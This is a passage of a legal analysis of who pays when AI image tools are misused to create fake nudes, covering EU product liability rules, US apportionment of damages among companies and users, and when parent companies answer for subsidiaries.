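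A *manufacturer* is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The app maker is the manufacturer of the app, and the model developer is the manufacturer of the model. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. A victim who can't find any liable company in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. This could help victims of undressing apps made overseas. An app store that acts only as an online marketplace is harder to hold liable, because the distributor rule applies to it only if it presents the app in a way that would make an average consumer think the store, or a trader under its control, was supplying it.

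A manufacturer is liable for defects in another company's component if the component is within the *manufacturer's control*, meaning that the manufacturer builds it in, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. An app maker that builds in a model is therefore liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. The model developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the app defective. If a user connects a downloaded model to a photo editor that accepts plug-ins, however, the editor's maker has not consented just by making the connection possible, or even by recommending certain brands. The victim would then have to pursue the model's developer.

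A manufacturer also keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect lies in software it still controls, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that hosts its model can change it at any time, so it probably couldn't rely on proof that its filters worked at launch. A developer that published its model's weights can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and the lawmakers did not intend a manufacturer to be liable where it can't control installation.

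A company that retrains a model can also become a manufacturer if the change is substantial. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Retraining an image model to remove its refusals, then offering the result commercially, would probably qualify. The original developer could then argue that the defect came later, but it can't easily say so about changes it authorised, because those remain within its control. A developer that sells a retraining service has plainly consented to the retraining it carries out. It is less clear whether a licence allowing anyone to alter a model amounts to consent to every alteration. If it does, developers of downloadable models could be liable for changes made by strangers, which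 seems a surprising result under a law meant to spare open-source work.

### The component maker's defence

The Directive has its own version of the American component-parts defence. The maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design, or from instructions the finished product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The outcome would again depend largely on whether the model produces fake nudes of people on a plain request or only after the app maker has bypassed its refusals.

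Unlike the American rule, the European defence has no separate test of participation, so a developer doesn't lose the defence merely by sending engineers to help an app maker with its filters. The developer must still prove where the defect came from, which could be difficult if its engineers helped make the design choices.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence might protect a developer whose model fails in a new way. It would be little use against a claim about fake nudes, since developers have known about that misuse for years. Member states may also remove the defence, and Finland, which has long excluded it, plans to keep doing so.

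### Joint liability and recourse

Under the Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. No contract between them can reduce what the victim may claim, and national law can't cap the amount. The company that pays can seek *recourse* (contribution or indemnity) from the others under national law.

Under the Directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Directive's example is someone exploiting a security flaw. That is deliberate wrongdoing, so the rule should also cover a user who exploits a missing filter. The victim must first prove that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the harm. A victim's own fault can still reduce the award, though it is hard to see how someone could be at fault for a fake made from their school photograph.

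Under the Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can make a binding agreement not to seek recourse from that company. A firm's partner and linked companies count towards its size, so a large group can't get this protection for a tiny subsidiary. The rule protects small suppliers of components, however, and AI supply chains often have a large model developer and a small app maker. If the victim collects from the developer, the rule doesn't stop the developer from pursuing the app maker. National laws may also omit this rule. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, as updated in August 2026) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left it out, and that the German government thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary.

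### Could a stranger in a fake image claim?

The right to compensation belongs to any natural person whom a defective product harms. The person need not have bought the product, used it or agreed to anything. A stranger in a fake image could therefore sue, but only for certain harms:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
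- loss or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes

A teenager who develops depression after classmates share a fake nude of her may have a claim. According to the Directive's preamble, psychological damage must be medically certified, affect her general state of health and potentially require treatment. She could then recover the cost of therapy, the wages she loses while too ill to work and, if national law allows it, compensation for her suffering.

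A victim who is humiliated but not ill probably has no claim under these rules, because neither an invasion of privacy nor pure financial loss is enough by itself. A teacher whose school dismisses her over a fake would therefore struggle to claim unless she could connect the loss to an illness. The data category doesn't help either, since copying and altering a photograph leaves the original intact. These victims would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

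Freeman and colleagues report that the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which might let more victims claim. But because member states may not depart from the Directive's level of protection, a company could argue that Dutch courts must interpret the law as including that requirement.

Even a victim with a diagnosis has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it. The preamble's examples of foreseeable misuse are mild, such as a worker losing concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. Under one of the Directive's shortcuts, a product is presumed defective if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, but this presumption rests on "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Someone making a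 fake nude of a classmate may be behaving predictably but is often breaking the law. The general test is wider, because courts must consider all the circumstances. A victim could argue that the public is entitled to expect an image tool to refuse to undress a child, whoever asks.

The company could also argue that the harm came from a picture, since the preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as media files, from product liability. A Florida judge similarly distinguished Character.AI's design from its chatbots' words. European courts have not yet decided how the distinction applies to images.

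The Directive may help victims most with evidence. A victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The three-year time limit doesn't start until she knows, or should know, which company is responsible, which helps a victim who doesn't yet know whose model an app uses.

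### How far the member states have got

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, of the 27 member states, had finished writing the rules into national law. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the German parliament's vote, and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the bill had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that German rules covering apps and AI systems start on 9 December.

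Austria was much further behind. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that the government had still not put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. But a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so her rights may depend for a while on where she lives.

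Victims will also have to rely mainly on the Directive. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate AI liability proposal that would have helped victims suing over a company's fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### How American states divide the bill

Maryland and Massachusetts still use joint and several liability. Florida and Tennessee generally use several liability, and other states fall in between. In Texas, a defendant owes the full amount only if the jury assigns it more than half the responsibility. California voters changed their state's rule in 1986. Negligent defendants there are now jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as humiliation and distress.

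Suppose a jury awards a victim $1 million and assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the user, 30 percent to the model company and 20 percent to the app maker. The user cannot pay anything. For California, assume $200,000 of the damages is for economic losses and $800,000 is for distress.

| Rule | Victim collects if both companies can pay | Victim collects if only the model company can pay |
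| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Several liability, but a company that failed to guard against the user's act also owes the user's share | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| California's rule for negligence | $600,000 | $440,000 |

California's rule is much worse for victims of fake images than for victims of car crashes, because distress makes up so much of the loss from fake images. In the first column, the two companies owe all of the $200,000 but only half of the $800,000. Californian courts relax the rule for strict product liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a bicycle case, an appeal court held companies in the chain of distribution of one defective product jointly liable for non-economic losses too. If a court treated the model company and the app maker as one such chain, the victim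 could probably collect $600,000 from the model company alone.

Under the Texas rule, a single percentage point can change how much the victim collects. With the shares in the example, no company is above the threshold, so the victim collects $500,000. If the jury had assigned 51 percent to the model company, that company would have owed the entire $1 million.

### When a careless company answers for a crime

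The third row of the table shows an exception some states make when a company's job was to protect the victim from the wrongdoer. The American Law Institute supported this exception in its 2000 Restatement on dividing liability. Under section 14, anyone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. In the example, the model company would owe 80 percent, its own 30 plus the user's 50.

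The exception exists because a careless company looks almost innocent next to someone who set out to hurt the victim, so jurors give it a small share of the fault. The company would then pay least when the harm it should have prevented has happened. In *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a store's parking lot in Florida sued over poor security. The Florida Supreme Court would not let the defendants reduce what they owed by asking the jury to assign some of the fault to the gunman. The Tennessee Supreme Court took a similar view the same year in *Turner v. Jordan*, where a psychiatric patient had attacked a nurse and the psychiatrist wanted to share the blame with his patient.

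Defendants reply that the exception makes a company pay for someone else's malice, and that jurors can weigh the company's fault against the wrongdoer's. A California appeal court accepted a division of fault in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), in which a bar's customer was assaulted in its parking lot. The jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the customer. Florida's legislature has also sided with defendants, and since 2023 jurors there must consider the criminal's fault in cases about security on property.

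The exception would suit an AI company that promised to block sexual images of real people but didn't. It is harder to apply to a developer of a general model that made no promise and had no dealings with the victim, because she must first show that the developer had a duty to protect her from this particular misuse. Where a court recognises that duty, the argument for the exception is strong, because without it the duty would do little for anyone harmed by a user who has no money.

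### What juries have done

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A driver using it had reached for a dropped phone when his car ran through a junction in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. Compensation came to about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million because Florida uses several liability. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which aren't divided by share of responsibility because they are meant to punish a defendant.

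The verdict suggests that jurors will hold a technology company responsible even when a human was more to blame. But the driver's share of the compensation was two thirds, which shows how much can depend on the human's ability to pay. The driver was careless, while a user who makes fake nudes does so on purpose, so jurors might assign the user a larger share and leave the company less to pay.

A young woman told a Los Angeles jury that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive and had damaged her mental health as a child. In March 2026 the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube negligent. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The verdict is evidence that jurors can divide responsibility for a psychological injury between two technology companies,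 but it doesn't show how they would divide it between a company and a malicious user, because no such user was involved.

A closer comparison is the 2016 verdict for the sports broadcaster Erin Andrews. A stalker secretly filmed her naked in a Nashville hotel room and put the video online. The hotel had given him the room next to hers. The jury awarded her $55 million and put 51 percent of the fault on the stalker and 49 percent on the two companies that owned and ran the hotel. Jurors were evidently willing to give careless companies nearly half the blame for an intentional sexual humiliation. But the hotel staff had dealt with both people, which a model developer usually hasn't, and one jury's division of fault doesn't reliably predict another's.

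### Three American measures on AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't change the state's rules on dividing damages, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The law's main effect on apportionment is to prevent defendants from shifting blame to the AI itself, which can't pay damages. In a misuse case, the company will usually blame the user, which AB 316 still allows.

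The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would do more to decide which company is liable. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failures. A deployer, roughly a company that uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. An app maker that retrained a model to remove its refusals could therefore be liable as a developer, much as it could in Europe. The harder case is an app maker that doesn't change the model but advertises it for undressing people. A court would have to decide whether selling it for that purpose is misuse.

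The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would clearly help someone harmed by an AI agent that broke into a computer system without being told to. Its value to a victim of misuse is doubtful, because a fake nude is usually what the user intended. A victim might argue that the developer never intended its model to make such images, but then almost any misuse would count as unintended, and the word would do little to limit liability.

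### Should the richest company pay for the others?

Critics of joint and several liability often cite *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987). A woman was hurt on a miniature racetrack when her fiancé drove into the back of her car. The jury put 85 percent of the fault on him, 14 percent on her and 1 percent on Disney. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86 percent of the damages. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule. A similar rule for AI would give lawyers a strong incentive to look for a wealthy model developer behind each small app and argue that the developer was at least slightly at fault.

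Supporters reply that the company that pays can use its right of recourse. In the worked example, a model company that has paid the full $1 million can recover the app maker's $200,000. Joint liability therefore needn't change who finally pays, as long as every company can pay its share. It does shift the task of recovering the app maker's share from the victim to the model company, which will find it easier because it has a contract with the app maker. The model company can also protect itself in advance by requiring app makers to carry insurance or refusing to supply those that won't, whereas the victim had no chance to choose any of the companies.

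But the model company in the example would recover nothing from the user. If the app maker contributed only its own share, the model company would bear $800,000 despite being only 30 percent responsible. Some legal systems would make the app maker share the user's unpaid $500,000. Dividing that amount in proportion to the companies' own shares would leave the model company with $600,000 and the app maker with $400,000. That seems fairer between the two companies, but it doesn't work if the app maker can't pay either.

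When the user can't pay, several liability leaves the loss with the victim, who did nothing wrong, while joint liability shifts it to a company that supplied a defective product or failed to take care. The case for protecting the victim is strong when the company's failure was serious and closely related to the crime. It is weaker when the company's share of fault is 1 percent, as Disney's was. A threshold of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, below which a company would owe only its own share, would deal with that case while still protecting other victims.

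Recourse also depends on bargaining power. A large model developer can write an indemnity into its standard terms and recover the full compensation from a small app maker, even if the model was the main cause of the harm. The Directive prevents such a clause from harming the victim, but gives small app makers no special protection against it. Joint liability could then burden the weaker company more than the richer one, although its critics fear the opposite.

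## The view that each company in a group answers only for itself

If a victim wins against a model company with no money, its parent ordinarily doesn't have to pay. The parent has the same *limited liability* as any other shareholder, so it risks only what it invested. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2023), a survey of Texas law, gives the usual exception, which is that owners are liable if there is an independent basis for it, such as when they committed the wrong themselves or guaranteed the debt. People who defend separate liability for AI groups think the law needs few exceptions beyond that one.

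### The case for separate liability

The best-known argument for this view is that limited liability makes it easier for companies to raise money. If shareholders had to pay a company's debts, someone who owned a thousandth of an AI company could lose her house to one large judgment. She would have to study the company's safety practices before buying and keep monitoring them afterwards. She would also need to know how rich the other shareholders were, because plaintiffs would pursue whoever could pay. Few people would buy shares on those terms, and hardly anyone would spread their savings across hundreds of companies. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2025), a teaching text, quotes a former president of Columbia University who considered the limited liability corporation a greater discovery than any other. The same text acknowledges that the rule leaves some injured people paying their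 own hospital bills, and lets owners take large risks and leave others with the losses.

The argument is weaker for a parent that owns a whole subsidiary. Such a parent can monitor its subsidiary fairly easily, and its own shareholders keep their limited liability even if the parent has to pay. Limited liability also came before modern corporate groups. Brown (2009) recounts in *Texas High Court Rejects Single Business Enterprise Theory* that American states began limiting shareholders' liability in the mid-19th century, but that a corporation generally needed special permission to own shares in another until about the early 20th century. The legislators who introduced limited liability were probably thinking mostly of individual investors.

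Defenders reply that a parent deciding whether to fund a risky project is in much the same position as an individual investor. A profitable software group might never start work on an experimental medical model if one disaster could bankrupt the whole group. A separate subsidiary lets the group decide in advance how much to risk.

Keeping companies separate also lets lenders know whose assets they can reach. A bank that lends to a group's payroll software company has to examine only that company. If courts pooled the group's assets, the bank would also have to worry about lawsuits over another group company's image model, and would charge more interest. This is a good argument when applied to banks, which choose their borrowers, but not to the victim of a fake nude, who had no such choice. Pooling could hurt some victims too, since people injured by the payroll company would have to share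 its assets with people injured by the image model.

The remaining argument is that making the parent pay punishes people who did nothing wrong if nobody there worked on the model or knew of the danger. When people at the parent did take part, the victim can sue the parent for what they did, without any special rule for groups.

### United States v. Bestfoods

The U.S. Supreme Court's main decision on that distinction concerns a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the plant. The subsidiary kept the old managers and continued to pollute the site. Several of its officers and directors also held positions at CPC. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The federal government expected the clean-up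 to cost tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC, among others, under a 1980 statute that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay.

The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator because it had owned the subsidiary, chosen its board and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. An appeals court disagreed by seven votes to six. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), Justice David Souter wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that both courts had made mistakes.

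The trial judge had confused two kinds of liability. *Derivative liability* makes a parent pay for what its subsidiary did, and the Court held that the government could establish it only by piercing the corporate veil. Owning a subsidiary and controlling it as shareholders normally do is not enough. *Direct liability* covers the parent's own acts, so it depends on how the parent dealt with the plant, not on how firmly it controlled the subsidiary that owned it. To be an operator, the parent had to manage or direct work specifically connected with the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

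Shared directors don't make a parent liable either. Courts presume that people who hold posts at both companies "change hats" and act for the subsidiary when they do its work. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from what is normal for such directors, and is weakest when they do something plainly bad for the subsidiary but good for the parent.

The appeal court defined direct liability too narrowly, limiting it to cases where the parent ran the plant in the subsidiary's place or alongside it in a joint venture. The Supreme Court held that a parent could also be liable if a director of both companies was really serving the parent when running the plant, or if an employee of the parent with no post at the subsidiary directed work there. G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, might have been such an employee. He worked only for CPC, yet the trial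 judge found that he had issued instructions on how the subsidiary should answer regulators. The Court thought this was enough to raise the question of CPC's liability, but it sent the case back without deciding because the two sides disagreed about how much Williams had done.

If a parent owned a model company, *Bestfoods* would protect the parent when it monitored performance, approved budgets and set general safety policy. The Court listed such activities as normal for an investor. If the parent's own head of safety, who had no job at the model company, decided which image requests the model would refuse, that person would be in much the same position as Williams. A parent executive on the model company's board would benefit from the presumption. She might lose it if she ordered the model company to drop a filter, at the model company's own legal risk, to bring more traffic to the parent's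 social network.

The comparison has limits because the Court in *Bestfoods* was interpreting a pollution statute that specifically covers operators. A victim of a fake nude would usually sue in negligence or product liability, and would have to show that the parent itself owed her a duty or supplied the product. Still, the Court took its rules about shareholders and shared directors from general corporate law, so judges could apply them in an AI case. Those rules could also harm safety, because a parent may see the least legal risk in leaving the details to its subsidiary.

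### How courts decide whether to pierce the veil

If the parent did nothing wrong itself, the victim has to persuade a court to pierce the subsidiary's corporate veil. In New York, according to a decision on FindLaw, she must show that the owners completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used this domination to commit a fraud or wrong that injured her. Florida similarly requires her to show that the owner controlled the company so fully that it had no independent existence, that the owner used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

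Plaintiffs usually try to prove domination by showing that a company started with too little money for its business, mixed its funds with its owner's, or kept no proper records and held no board meetings. In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a case in which a court found complete domination partly because the parent gave its subsidiary money essentially to pay bills as they came due.

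A parent nearly always controls a subsidiary it wholly owns, so fraud or injustice is usually harder to prove than control. Creating a subsidiary to limit losses is not improper in itself, because that is one of the main reasons people form companies. An unpaid judgment against the subsidiary isn't normally enough to prove injustice either, because limited liability would then fail to protect the parent whenever the subsidiary couldn't pay.

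Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) covered about 1,600 American decisions and found that courts had pierced the corporate veil in roughly 40 percent of them. Courts did so less often in tort cases than in contract cases, and never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 decisions and found an overall rate of nearly half, with tort plaintiffs doing better than contract plaintiffs. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries and found a rate of about one in five.

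Matheson's figure is the most relevant to AI groups. These studies count only disputes that ended in a written decision. They leave out many hopeless claims, which lawyers don't bring, and some strong ones, which companies settle, so a victim's chance of success isn't necessarily one in five.

### SSP Partners v. Gladstrong

Some courts have treated closely connected companies as a *single business enterprise*, in which each company answers for the others. Texas appeal courts did so for about twenty years. Brown describes a 1996 case in which jurors considered whether two companies shared employees, accounting, a business name, officers, shareholders and a telephone number, though no single factor was essential.

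The Texas Supreme Court rejected the theory in a case about a cigarette lighter. A five-year-old boy had died in a house fire, and his parents blamed a lighter with a faulty child-resistant mechanism. They sued SSP Partners, which ran the shops where his aunt had bought the lighter, and Gladstrong USA, which had imported it. Each settled for $1.6 million. SSP then sought reimbursement from Gladstrong USA. Texas law requires a product's manufacturer to indemnify an innocent seller, but Gladstrong USA had only imported the lighters. Its parent in Hong Kong had designed part of them and told the Chinese factory how to make them. SSP argued that the two Gladstrong companies were one business, so the subsidiary owed whatever the parent owed.

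In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Inv. (USA)* (2008), the Supreme Court of Texas held that companies are not liable for each other's obligations merely because they form a single business enterprise. The parent and subsidiary in that case shared profits, all but one of their employees belonged to the same family, and the parent called the subsidiary its "branch office". As Brown explains, the court thought that shared names, offices and staff might show how close two companies were, but gave almost no indication of whether anyone had abused limited liability. Liability required abuse of a kind Texas courts already recognised, such as fraud, evading an existing obligation or getting around a statute. According to Bloomberg Law's *I Am Not My Sister's Keeper* (2013), the court considered it lawful and "commonplace" to create affiliated companies that limit liability while pursuing common goals.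 The court sent the case back and left SSP free to try another theory.

Under this rule, the timing of an AI group's reorganisation could matter. A parent isn't evading an existing obligation if it puts a risky model into a new subsidiary before anyone has been hurt, but it probably is if it moves the model company's valuable assets to a sister company after victims have sued.

Brown, writing for a business-friendly advocacy group, welcomed the decision because it made liability easier to predict. She also reported that Texas was the only state whose highest court had clearly rejected the theory, while eleven other states, including California, had recognised it in some form. The National Law Review reports that South Carolina's highest court has since adopted the Texas requirement of abuse. Ricks (2025), in *The Political Commitment of the Supreme Court of Texas*, argues that in cases about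 controlling owners the Texas court has gone beyond the law, and sometimes against it, because of a political commitment to protecting those owners.

The U.S. Supreme Court also treated affiliated companies as separate in *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), a trademark case. The lower courts had included the profits of affiliates that had not been sued in the award. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *No End-Run Piercing*, the Court unanimously reversed because the statute allows recovery only of the "defendant's profits". The ruling depends on the wording of that statute, but plaintiffs in other cases who sue one member of a group may also be unable to collect from the rest.

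### Which state's law applies

American courts usually decide whether to pierce a company's veil under the law of the state where that company is incorporated, although some use the law of the state where the victim sues. If a Tennessee victim sues a Delaware subsidiary and its parent, a court might therefore apply Tennessee law to decide whether the model was defective and Delaware law to decide whether the parent must pay. *Bestfoods* left open whether federal or state law governs veil piercing in pollution cases.

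This matters for AI groups because many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Matthew Bender's *Delaware Corporation Law and Practice* (2013) found only "a handful of reported cases" in which Delaware courts had pierced the veil. Courts normally apply the law of the state where the subsidiary is incorporated, not the parent's. xAI began as a Nevada company, while SpaceX has been a Texas company since 2024. If a separate xAI subsidiary couldn't pay a judgment and the victim tried to hold SpaceX liable as its owner, a court would probably start with Nevada's statute, which requires a risk of fraud or manifest injustice, rather than with *SSP Partners*.

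Defenders of this rule say it lets investors know the risks of owning a company, wherever its products cause harm. But the group chooses where to incorporate each subsidiary, and the victim has no say. A group that expects lawsuits over an image model can put the model in a subsidiary incorporated in whichever state protects owners best.

### Why Alphabet left the Garcia case

When Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, she named both Google and its parent, Alphabet. In May 2025 Judge Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet and let most of those against Google proceed. Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reported the dismissal without explaining it, which could make it look like a ruling that parent companies aren't liable.

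A footnote in the order shows that Garcia told Judge Conway at a hearing on 28 April that she wished to drop Alphabet. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not by itself prevent Garcia from suing Alphabet again. Conway never decided whether a parent company could be liable for Google's conduct.

The order doesn't give Garcia's reasons. At the same hearing the defendants said only Google held a licence to Character Technologies' model, which would have made Alphabet's own involvement harder to prove. Garcia also had little to gain from a second defendant in the same group, because Google could pay any likely judgment itself.

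Conway came closer to the veil question when she considered the app maker's founders. They argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived elsewhere. Garcia answered that they were the company's *alter egos*, meaning that they and the company were really the same. She alleged that the founders had controlled the company, built much of its model and left behind a shell, and Conway thought these allegations could conceivably support her argument. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days. The ruling addressed only whether the court could hear the claims against the founders and did not decide whether they were liable.

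The claims against Google rested on its own alleged conduct, so they are consistent with separate liability. After the January 2026 settlement, the court closed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' cases.

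### A model company with almost no money

Separate liability is hardest to defend when the parent deliberately underfunds the subsidiary. Suppose the parent in the hypothetical case gives its model company $50,000 and no insurance, and takes the licence fees out every month. A victim then wins $1 million against the model company. If each company answers only for itself, she collects at most $50,000, although the group may have earned far more from the model.

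She could ask a court to pierce the veil on the ground that the company had too little money for such a risky business. The monthly withdrawals would help her case more than the small starting sum, because they suggest the parent was emptying the company. She might also use *fraudulent transfer* law, which lets creditors recover some payments a company made while it couldn't pay its debts and without getting fair value in return. This would recover particular payments without making the parent liable for everything. Neither route would be promising if the model company had simply never earned much.

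New York's highest court faced a similar problem in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi had run over a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with only one or two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The majority ruled that his companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay personally. They thought the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low.

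Defenders of separate liability would say the same about AI. A law could require every company that offers an image model to carry a certain amount of insurance or keep a certain amount of capital. Everyone would know the amount in advance, and courts wouldn't have to study bank accounts and board minutes after each injury. Such a law would also protect people harmed by an independent start-up, which has no parent company to sue. An insurer that might have to pay claims would have reason to check a company's safeguards before selling it a policy.

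This is a strong reply if legislatures pass such laws and set the minimum high enough. The minimum is hard to set because nobody has much experience of how many people a model will hurt or how much courts will award them. If it is too low, a group can comply with the law and still leave most of the loss with victims, as the taxi owner did. If it is too high, small developers may have to close while large groups carry on. Insurers may also refuse to cover sexual deepfakes, or exclude them from ordinary policies, and a duty to insure would then work more like a ban.

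## The view that a parent company should answer for its group

Supporters of group liability think whoever takes the profits should also bear the losses. A parent that puts $50,000 into its model company and withdraws the licence fees every month gains from each new customer but loses very little when a user hurts someone. The parent chose how much money to leave in the model company, and could have left more or bought insurance. It can also read the model company's test results, replace its managers and order the company to add a filter.

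Compulsory insurance would pay victims only up to the legal minimum. A parent that had to cover the rest would have to treat the full likely loss as a cost of the business. It is hard to decide when a parent should pay, since few courts will make it pay merely because it owns the subsidiary's shares.

### Four ways to reach the parent

Apart from ordinary veil piercing, a victim has four main routes to a parent or a new owner.

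| Route | What the victim must prove | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Both companies agreed that the subsidiary would act for the parent, and under its control, in the dealings that caused the harm | The parent, for what its agent did |
| Single business enterprise | The companies operated as one business and, in most places that accept the theory, treating them as separate would be unjust | The companies that made up the business |
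| The parent's own duty of care | The parent took some responsibility for the dangerous activity, was careless, and so helped to cause the harm | The parent, for its own fault |
| Successor liability | The buyer merged with the company at fault, agreed to take on its liabilities, or fits an exception | The buyer |

Agency, enterprise and successor claims only extend the model company's liability to its parent or buyer, so they fail if the model company has a good defence, such as having supplied a sound component. A claim that the parent broke its own duty doesn't depend on the subsidiary's liability in the same way.

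Agency is attractive to victims because it requires no fraud, but control through share ownership is not enough. The parent must have agreed that the subsidiary would act on its behalf in the particular business at issue. If a parent tells its model company to run an image tool for the parent's own customers, under the parent's instructions, the model company may be its agent for that tool only. Even then, the parent is usually liable only if it authorised the harmful conduct or controlled how the subsidiary did the work.

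The enterprise theory goes back at least to a 1947 article by Adolf Berle, an American law professor, who argued that courts should look at the actual business and not at the separate companies its owners had divided it into. California's courts accept a version of this. In *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), an appeal court held that affiliated companies could be liable as one enterprise if their interests had merged and treating them separately would lead to an unfair result. The unfairness requirement brings the theory close to veil piercing, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected a looser version that lacked this requirement.

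An enterprise claim may also fail to reach the owner. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the New York taxi case, the judges explained that treating the ten taxi companies as one business would let the injured man collect from the other nine, but not from the man who owned them all. A victim of AI misuse might be able to collect enough from a sister company with cash or valuable chips. To collect from a parent this way, she would have to show that it took part in the business and didn't merely hold the shares.

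### The parent's own duty of care

English courts have been reluctant to treat a corporate group as one company. In *Adams v. Cape Industries* (1990), people injured by asbestos dust from a factory in Texas had won a judgment there and tried to collect it in England from Cape, a British mining group. The Court of Appeal refused to treat Cape and its subsidiaries as a single unit. It accepted that a group may use separate companies so that future liabilities fall on one and not the others.

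Cape lost another asbestos case in 2012 because the claimant relied on what the parent itself had done. David Chandler had worked for a Cape subsidiary around 1960, loading bricks beside a factory whose open sides let asbestos dust escape. By the time he learned that he had asbestosis, the subsidiary no longer existed and no insurance policy covered his illness. In *Chandler v. Cape* the Court of Appeal held that the parent had owed him a duty directly. Lady Justice Arden emphatically denied that this was veil piercing. She said a parent could owe such a duty to a subsidiary's employees where:

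- the two companies' businesses were the same in the relevant respect
- the parent knew more, or should have known more, about health and safety in the industry
- the parent knew, or should have known, that the subsidiary's way of working was unsafe
- the parent should have foreseen that the subsidiary or its workers would rely on it to use that knowledge to protect them

Cape's own medical and scientific staff had studied asbestos, and Cape had long been involved in its subsidiary's health and safety arrangements. A parent that runs a central AI safety team for several model companies is in a similar position. The team may know that a certain kind of request gets past image filters, and a subsidiary with few safety staff may be waiting for the team's advice.

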